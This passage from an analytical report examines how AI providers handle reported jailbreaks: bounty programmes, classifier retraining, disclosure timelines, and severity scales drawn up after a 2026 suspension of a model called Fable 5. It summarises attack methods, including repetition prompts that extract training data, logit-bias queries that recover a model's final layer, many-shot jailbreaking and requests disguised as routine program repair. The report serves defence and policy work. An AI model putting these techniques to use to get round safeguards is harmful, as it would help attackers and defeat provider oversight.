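That first bug bounty programme ran for two months. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in total. Testers had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's, although nine reports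 got past six.

The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Few customers would pay for such a model. Sharma and colleagues later trained a much less restrictive version but tested it mainly with automated attacks.

The outside testers also exposed a fault unrelated to the classifiers' judgement. The system had been sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Keeping the classifier's design secret would not have protected Anthropic from this mistake.

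Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first to finish and $20,000 to the first to finish with a universal method, and it added prizes for the other two, for a total of $55,000. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, classes another of the four jailbreaks as borderline universal in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

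Anthropic had made the demonstration easier to attack than a commercial service. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It says that on a live service it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the system when it found a weakness. The challenge therefore tested the published design without much of the protection that hosting makes possible.

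Willison (2025) objected that the first programme had set a universal jailbreak as its goal. He thought a partial jailbreak, which worked on only some of the questions, would also reveal worrying gaps. This is a fair criticism of what people can conclude from the results, because an attacker who already knows most of what he needs may be missing only one answer.

The January 2026 version was more practical, and Cunningham and colleagues were just as open about its design. They published the formula that combines the two scores for a suspicious exchange, which gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate classifier a weight of 0.45. Testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours and was not universal.

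One jailbreak is too few to show that the new system is stronger than the old one. At the old two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The results also depend on who does the testing. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

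Nobody has compared the same classifiers with a published and a secret design, so we don't know how much Anthropic's openness helps attackers. Even testers who knew the architecture could not break the system quickly. AISI's automated search needed only the system's decisions to block or allow, so it would presumably have worked even if Anthropic had published nothing. Hiding the scores and limiting queries probably protect the classifiers more than hiding the architecture would.

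### Telling users what is blocked

A provider can also publish its rules. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back online after a US government order had forced its withdrawal, it published a detailed list of which cybersecurity work the classifiers should block and which they should allow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
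| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

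An attacker can use the list to choose which kinds of legitimate work to imitate. But most attackers could guess that a model sold to programmers will help with debugging, and could learn much of the rest by sending a few dozen requests. The list also doesn't give the exact threshold at which the classifiers block a request. Anthropic can widen the safety margin to block more borderline requests without changing the categories. It did this for Fable 5, and says the classifiers may change again as it learns from their use.

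Honest users gain more from the list. A hospital's security team can see in advance that Fable 5 is likely to refuse a penetration test and plan to use something else. Outside experts can also dispute the rules, for example by objecting that Anthropic blocks penetration testing, which it acknowledges is part of security professionals' everyday work. They could not argue this properly if they had to infer the policy from scattered refusals.

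Anthropic takes the same view of its system prompts, and makes no attempt to block techniques that get Claude to reveal them.

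## How a reported attack becomes a fix

A report protects nobody until the provider acts on it. Staff have to confirm that the attack works, decide how serious it is and choose a remedy. Before deploying it, they need to check that it doesn't block honest users, and afterwards they need to look for variants that still get through. Since blocking one wording of a jailbreak may leave others working, the provider may have to repeat the process each time someone finds a new variant.

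### Confirming the report

A useful report includes the attack method as well as the harmful answer, because a provider can't do much with the answer alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons in Google's AI products and found that they let a user complain about a response but not describe the jailbreak that produced it.

Staff then try to reproduce the attack. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, when an attack fails, staff can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault appears only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

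This also makes it hard to confirm that a fix works. If 300 attempts all fail after the fix, the provider can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. An attacker who resends requests automatically could still use a method that works once in 200 tries.

The provider also has to judge how severe an attack is, and the finder may disagree. Gleave's organisation tests models for many leading developers, but he and Barton-Cooper say that companies dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. They add that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing.

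Some of these disagreements are probably honest. In January 2024 the file-storage company Dropbox sent OpenAI two findings about its models. According to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), OpenAI confirmed that one of them exposed training data. The other was that short requests could occupy OpenAI's servers for ten minutes or more. OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug, but it added a time limit for such requests.

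### Choosing a remedy

The provider has four main remedies, and it can use several together.

| Remedy | Speed | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the API | Immediate once the provider decides, though the decision can take months | Any attack that needs the feature | Honest customers lose the feature too |
| Update a classifier | Days, if the provider has examples | The reported method and many close variants | False alarms, and variants it misses |
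| Ban accounts | Potentially immediate | One attacker, whatever the method | The attacker can open new accounts, and other people can use the method |
| Retrain the model | Usually the slowest | In principle, the weakness itself | May only make the attack harder |

Providers can update classifiers quickly because they are separate from the model. Replacing a classifier does not change how the model writes code or translates letters, whereas retraining the model requires checking all its other abilities again. Anthropic chose a classifier update for Fable 5 in June 2026.

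An improvement made by retraining goes wherever the model goes, while a filter protects only the service that uses it. The difference mattered in 2023, after researchers reported a way to extract training data from ChatGPT and OpenAI acted on their report. A reporter for The Decoder found that the attack still worked on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*), probably because OpenAI's fix had not reached Microsoft's version. A provider can update every user at once only if it controls every place where the model runs.

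### Testing for false alarms and variants

A new filter that blocks a jailbreak perfectly can still refuse too many ordinary requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, raising the refusal rate by a tenth of a percentage point blocks another 10,000 requests daily. The provider can estimate the increase in advance by running the filter on ordinary conversations, or by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

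The provider also has to test variants of the reported attack, and OpenAI's first response to the ChatGPT flaw did not block all of them. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes the original attack, in which a repetitive prompt made the model abandon its usual chat style and sometimes write out passages from its training data. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. Around the time they published, OpenAI began to filter prompts that repeated a single token. In January 2024, Dropbox's engineers found that a slightly different kind of repetition still worked, and that it also affected GPT-4.

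Dropbox had a result with the new variant by 8 January and reported the flaw on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days to deal with it, but Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter was blocking the variant by 29 January. OpenAI needed at most five days, presumably because it already had a filter to extend. By then Dropbox had known about the variant for about three weeks, most of them before OpenAI knew.

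OpenAI could have looked for such variants before Dropbox did. The obvious way to do this at scale is to have another language model write them.

### Learning from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) doubted that anyone could build a defence that resists every jailbreak, so in *Rapid Response* they measured how much a defence improves after it is given a few examples of successful attacks.

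The researchers used six published jailbreak strategies against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. A classifier called Llama Guard 2 checked each incoming request. The researchers gave each defence between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy, then tested it on new harmful requests. Some test attacks used the same strategy as the examples, while others used a variant not included in them, such as one with deliberate misspellings or a different code.

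One example is very little to learn from, so the team generated more using what they call jailbreak proliferation. A language model summarised the example's strategy and imitated it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some of the imitations were poor, but the defences could still learn from the rest.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material:

- training the classifier further on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests
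- writing text-matching rules that block phrases typical of the attacks
- training a simple statistical model on numerical summaries of the requests
- showing the classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new request
- adding a reminder to each request that steers the model away from harmful answers

Training the classifier further worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The text-matching rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but their effectiveness fell much more against the variants than the classifier's did.

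Attacks succeeded much less often when the classifier was trained on more imitations. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% after training on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% after training with all the imitations. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations reduced successes by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady from one model to the next.

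The improved classifier also caused few extra refusals. The team tested this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, after filtering out inappropriate material. They set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate about the same as before. But they had also trained it on harmless requests from WildChat, which they acknowledge probably helped. A provider whose customers often ask about chemistry or computer security might see more false alarms.

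Training the eight-billion-parameter classifier took only one pass through 10,000 to 12,000 requests, which a large provider could do quickly. Getting the first example of an attack is harder. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, using a method too slow or expensive to run live. If nobody notices or reports the attack, the provider has no example to imitate.

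The unseen variants are also an easier test than a determined attacker's would be, because the researchers designed them in advance and nobody adjusted them to beat the retrained classifier. If half of an attacker's attempts worked before the update, a 93.6% cut would leave a success rate of 3.2%, and an attacker who made 50 separate variants would have about an 80% chance that at least one worked. For the familiar attacks, the same method gives about 10%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't really true, but the gap between seen and unseen attacks still matters more when people can keep trying. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who learn how the response system works may design attacks around it, and they call for more research on this.

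Rapid response works better against misuse that requires weeks of help from a jailbroken model, because a fix in the first few days can prevent most of the harm. The fix comes too late when an attacker needs only one answer, since they already have it.

Later evidence suggests that quick updates haven't ended the problem. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) also describes classifiers as quick to retrain, but presents a way to get known jailbreaks past them. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had worked to block in GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits reasonably well with the results of Peng and colleagues, since even their best defence was weaker against unseen attacks.

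### Three disclosures

Three disclosures from 2023 and 2024 are unusually well documented in public. The first two exposed a model's training data and part of its internals. They were not jailbreaks for obtaining harmful help, but the providers faced many of the same choices as they would with a jailbreak.

| | Training data from ChatGPT | Part of a model's parameters | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
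| Discovery | 11 July 2023; researchers understood it on 31 July | Method found in 2020; researchers saw its use against commercial APIs in October 2023 | Anthropic gives no date |
| Private notice | OpenAI, 30 August 2023 | Affected providers and several others, December 2023 | Other AI developers before publication, no dates given |
| Provider's action | OpenAI filtered repetitive prompts around November 2023 and extended the filter by 29 January 2024 | Google, then OpenAI on 3 March 2024, restricted a combination of API features | Anthropic put some defences in place before publication |
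| Publication | 28 November 2023 | March 2024 | 2 April 2024 |
| What remained open | The model had still memorised the text | More expensive versions of the attack | Variants that might evade the defences |

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' own account of the first case, shows that finders can take weeks to understand what they have found. One of the researchers noticed the odd behaviour while working on something else, and the team took 20 days to realise that the strange text came from training data. They spent another 30 days preparing a draft for OpenAI, and the 90-day embargo began only after that. OpenAI therefore did not know about the attack for the first 50 of the 140 days between discovery and publication.

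Other people had come close to the same discovery. Dropbox found in April 2023 that repetitive text could disrupt ChatGPT models, and it published its findings that summer, believing then that the model had made up the strange replies. Nasr and colleagues add that several independent researchers found the underlying trick in early August, also without recognising that the output contained training data. The embargo therefore hid what the trick could do more than the trick itself. An attacker who knew of the odd behaviour would only have had to search for some of the output online to see where it came from.

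After publication, outsiders could see that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed, but not exactly what OpenAI had done. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reported that some of the published prompts no longer worked, and OpenAI did not immediately answer its questions. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* found that ChatGPT now flagged requests to repeat words forever as a breach of its rules.

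Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, describe two attacks that recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. Like Hall and colleagues, the researchers separate an attack from the flaws behind it. Here the flaws were that ChatGPT had memorised some of its training data and that users could make it stop following its chat training. Adding a filter or a rule does not remove memorised text from a model.

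*Part of a model's parameters.* The second case went more smoothly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They had permission from OpenAI, which confirmed the results, and they deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the internal size of the newer GPT-3.5 models. They notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack affected them.

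Another team also found this flaw at about the same time, which Carlini and colleagues cite as a sign that malicious people would probably have found it as well. In both cases where the dates are public, someone else had found at least part of the attack before the researchers published. Two cases are too few to estimate how often attacks are rediscovered, but they suggest that a 90-day embargo on a simple attack is risky.

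The third case, many-shot jailbreaking, was a jailbreak in the usual sense. The attacker fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. The paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking* reports that the attack worked on models from several companies, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Anthropic found the attack and also provided one of the affected models, so it could prepare its own defences before it told competitors.

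Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that the company published the attack to get help with a flaw it found difficult to fix. It also expected others to find the attack soon, if they hadn't already, because researchers had studied shorter versions. Anthropic judged that models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, which made the decision to publish easier than it would be for a comparable jailbreak today.

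### Why some flaws are easier to close

The attack on model parameters depended on two API features that few ordinary users would miss if they were removed. One returned the probabilities of likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the chance that the model would choose a particular token. By using both, an attacker could learn enough about the scores behind those probabilities to reconstruct the model's final layer.

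The model's final layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to produce l scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A model might have a few thousand internal numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Because h is much smaller than l, the scores from different prompts cannot vary independently, and an attacker can use the pattern in them to work out h and, after a mathematical transformation, W.

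A provider can cut off this information by barring requests that use both features. The server can enforce this rule without interpreting the text or inferring what the customer intends, so attackers can't get around it by changing their wording. The rule applies to everyone who uses that API as soon as the provider switches it on.

Google and OpenAI restricted the use of logit bias together with token scores, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper when an attacker has both features. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attacks they tested, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as constraining what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses. The team also considered adding random noise to the scores, which could make the model less useful,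 and limiting how often customers could use logit bias on one prompt, which would require the provider to track every customer's queries. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers' shorter account, Anthropic was never vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias.

A provider could also prevent many-shot jailbreaking completely by reducing the amount of text a model accepts, but customers would lose much of what they pay for. Models typically accepted about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some accepted a million by the time Anthropic published the attack. Customers use that space for long documents and large programs.

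The attack also exploits something that makes models useful, their ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Anthropic found that harmless learning and many-shot jailbreaking follow the same kind of statistical pattern, a power law. In simplified form, the model's resistance after n examples is

R(n) = C · n^(−α)

where C is the resistance at the first example and α sets how fast it falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the resistance by 2^(−α), so there is no point at which more examples stop helping the attacker.

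When Anthropic trained a model to refuse such prompts, the attack needed more examples but eventually worked. This is consistent with training having increased C and left α about the same. If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples the attacker needed. This would inconvenience the attacker, but a model that accepts a million tokens has room for the extra examples.

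Anthropic had more success with checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model. In one test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. But unlike a rule about API features, this kind of filter has to recognise suspicious patterns in ordinary text, so it might flag a teacher's file of sample dialogues or miss an attack written to resemble one.

### Can jailbreaks wait for a long-term solution?

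Google treats jailbreaks differently from ordinary security flaws. In its criteria for AI bug reports, Google (2023) classed a jailbreak in a user's own session as a content issue, ineligible for a bounty, and pointed people to a separate reporting channel. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google's later AI programme also excluded jailbreaks, although the company encouraged researchers to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

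Peng and colleagues found essentially that, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave have good evidence that a provider can respond quickly to a reported method. OpenAI's update five days after Dropbox's report also supports them. But Google has a good case that such updates leave the underlying weakness in place. The ChatGPT filter needed a second version within about two months, and Anthropic's attempt to train away many-shot jailbreaking only delayed the attack.

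Google could also argue that bounties work badly for jailbreaks. If thousands of prompts can exploit one weakness, a company might have to pay for many near-duplicates, a lot of them hard to reproduce. This is a reason to set strict payment rules, perhaps one reward for each distinct method, but a poor reason to give researchers no way to describe a method or find out what happened to their report. If the underlying weakness will take years to fix, the provider has to rely on classifiers in the meantime, and classifiers improve fastest when someone sends in an attack that got past them.

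## The Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 a leading commercial model was withdrawn for almost three weeks because of a report of a single jailbreak. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and neither could cite an accepted way to measure it. Anthropic drafted a severity scale soon afterwards, and an industry body published another in November. Both include a score for how easily attackers can obtain the method, so a secret jailbreak can rate as less severe than a public one.

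### The suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for use in defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Before the launch, government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

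Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards by presenting the task as routine program repair. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The government used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

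The order gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and had found a report that it believed was behind the order. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that recalling a model over such a finding would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

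*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a somewhat different account. It says that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. If so, Anthropic had some warning before the letter arrived. Anthropic's statement mentions no earlier request and says the company understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

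CNAS reports that the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". That is a reason to believe the jailbreak worked, but outsiders cannot judge from it what an attacker could have done with the jailbreak. Two weeks into the suspension, CNAS still considered the severity unresolved.

The Amazon report was private, but other people were publicly claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Wilson reported that outsiders had got past some of its restrictions. Anthropic said that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings. Keeping the Amazon report private therefore did not hide that people could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but it did prevent independent experts from checking whether the government or Anthropic was right about the danger. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI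 rulebook*, Techzine sided with Anthropic and called the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

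### How much the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic mainly argued that an attacker gained nothing from the jailbreak. It reports that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It gave the exploit demonstration to eight models, and all could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Anthropic had said in its first statement that other public models found the flaws without any jailbreak.

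This is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique. Someone who can get a model to search one program for flaws could try the same method on a harder program, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Haiku 4.5 would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to the Mythos class, but it does not describe any attempt to use the technique to elicit one. It also does not explain how much help the weaker models received, which matters because confirming a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

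The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic, which says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits but describes what Amazon obtained as routine defensive work. Writing an exploit can be routine defensive work, because defenders often write a small one to prove that a flaw is real, but the classifiers still let through something from a category they were supposed to stop.

A finding by UK AISI sounds more worrying than Amazon's. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its launch documents that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to long, multi-step tasks. Anthropic still maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably judged AISI's method too narrow to count. The government's order followed Amazon's finding, and without a common severity scale, nobody could easily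 say whether that was the more serious of the two.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new version of its classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique Amazon described in over 99% of cases, and that the rare answers that get through may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no rate for variants of the technique, which an attacker would try next.

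The update also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems.

Anthropic sends requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 instead and tells the user. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, blocking the technique on Fable 5 barely hinders an attacker. The new classifier makes more sense as a precaution against someone using the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find, a danger that Anthropic's tests on weaker models could not rule out.

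Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it includes no test results. The old safeguards were in place when the government issued its order, so if CAISI did consider them that strong, its assessment gives little support to the suspension. It also does not show how much the new classifier improved on the old safeguards.

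Anthropic's explanation of why it considered the jailbreak minor depends on the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and harmful requests usually score above 0.7. If the provider blocks everything above 0.7, an attacker can get an answer by rewording a harmful request so that its score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. If the provider blocks everything above 0.4, the same rewording fails, because the attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.4 instead of 0.1. However, the provider then also refuses every honest user whose request scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

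A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unblocks requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. Narrow jailbreaks that reach something truly harmful rank higher, and universal ones rank highest. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The margin is a sensible precaution, but it makes public claims of jailbreaks hard to interpret. The more harmless work a provider blocks, the more ways people will find to unblock it, and anyone who does can truthfully claim to have got past the safeguards. A provider can also use the margin to play down a real failure. Someone has to test whether a technique that works on borderline requests also works on dangerous ones, and outsiders cannot do that while the technique is secret.

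### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic announced Fable 5's return and its proposal for rating jailbreaks together, then published a fuller draft of the proposal once the model was back. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the company whose researchers found the jailbreak is also helping decide how to grade such findings. The draft covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks.

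The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to find its level.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 requires expert-level answers, or answers that greatly speed up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable answers lower the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

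Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization is the effort and skill needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack once the attacker knows the method. Skill here means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in breaking into computers. A jailbreak that takes great patience to operate could still produce work that impresses a professional hacker.

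Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level for techniques that a standard testing effort would find.

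The total is a minimum. Graders can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when they might do so:

- the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in its own right, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software
- the provider has no quick remedy, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model
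- the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another unfixed one

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of Java software that let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak used to find the same flaw today would rate only CJS-0, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

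The example shows that publicity can raise or lower a jailbreak's severity rating. A jailbreak becomes more severe when it becomes public, because more attackers can use it, but less severe when the flaw it found becomes public, because attackers no longer need the model to find that flaw. Graders therefore have to check whether the jailbreak or the flaw has become public.

Jailbreak severity is measured against existing tools, so scores can fall even as attackers become more dangerous overall. If open-weight models gradually learned to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find now, for example, the ratings of Fable 5 jailbreaks would fall towards CJS-0. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable for deciding whether one company should fix it, but falling scores would be poor evidence that the public had become safer.

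On Anthropic's own findings, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored zero for capability gain and so been rated CJS-0. A government official who suspected that the technique could find harder flaws would have scored it higher. A shared scale would have helped by narrowing the disagreement to one number, but the two sides would still have needed the same missing experiment to settle it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

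The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of a framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. Kumari summarises the framework in *Explained*, written for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The framework's four factors closely resemble Anthropic's. The Forum calls this an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

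*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework scores each factor from 0 to 3, considers both severity and likelihood, and uses capability gain to set a floor and a ceiling for the result. The ceiling would stop a trivial jailbreak from getting a high rating just because it is well known, and the floor would stop a very dangerous one from getting a low rating just because few people know about it. Anthropic's draft limits the influence of the other axes much less, because a capability gain of zero ends the grading but above zero every axis contributes to the sum.

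CNAS had proposed its own four axes in June, for the use of the US government. The three schemes overlap a good deal.

| What graders ask | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the new ability? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How much does the jailbreak cover? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | — |
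| Does it survive long tasks? | — | — | Depth |
| Who can get the method? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |

All three take into account how easily others can get the method, although software security offers some reasons for caution. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three established systems. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams therefore have separate tools for judging how bad a flaw is, how likely an attack is and how quickly to act, whereas the CJS scale combines most of this into one number.

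CVSS can consider whether working exploit code exists, but the formula assumes the worst case if the grader leaves that entry blank. DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme for rating threats to software, included a score for discoverability. Some security teams dropped that score or always set it to the maximum because they thought it rewarded security through obscurity.

### Does a secret deserve a lower score?

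Anthropic has a reasonable case for including discoverability. Attackers cannot use a method they do not have, so a jailbreak known only to a few trusted people is less likely to cause harm this week than one posted on a popular forum. A provider that can fix only one of them today should fix the public one.

Adding the scores is also more defensible than it looks. Risk depends on how many attackers have the method and on how much harm each can do, so the two should be multiplied. But if each extra point stands for a several-fold increase, the scores behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities:

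log(a × b) = log a + log b

On such a scale, a method that scores zero for discoverability is at the lowest level of availability but still carries some risk. How much risk depends on why it scored zero.

The "and/or" in Anthropic's definition can give the same method two conflicting scores. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential may still be easy for others to find, unlike one that takes months of specialist work. If it is easy enough that it "might as well be public", it deserves the full score under one part of the definition and zero under another.

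The Amazon jailbreak fits both parts quite well. Its finders did not publish it, and Anthropic and the government handled it privately. But it resembled a request that honest programmers make every day, so other people could have used it without realising it was a jailbreak. CNAS does not say whether the other companies in its account found the same method. If they did, it had several finders within three days of the model's release.

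The chance that an attacker gets a confidential method can be written as

P = 1 − (1 − L)(1 − F)

where L is the chance that it leaks and F is the chance that an attacker finds it independently, assuming that the two do not affect each other. Suppose L is 2%. For a hard method with F at 5%, P is about 7%. For an easy one with F at 95%, P is about 95%. Confidentiality alone would earn both a zero, though an attacker is almost certain to get one of them. The evidence on how often people find the same flaw again suggests that F varies a great deal between methods, so graders should estimate it before they give any credit for silence.

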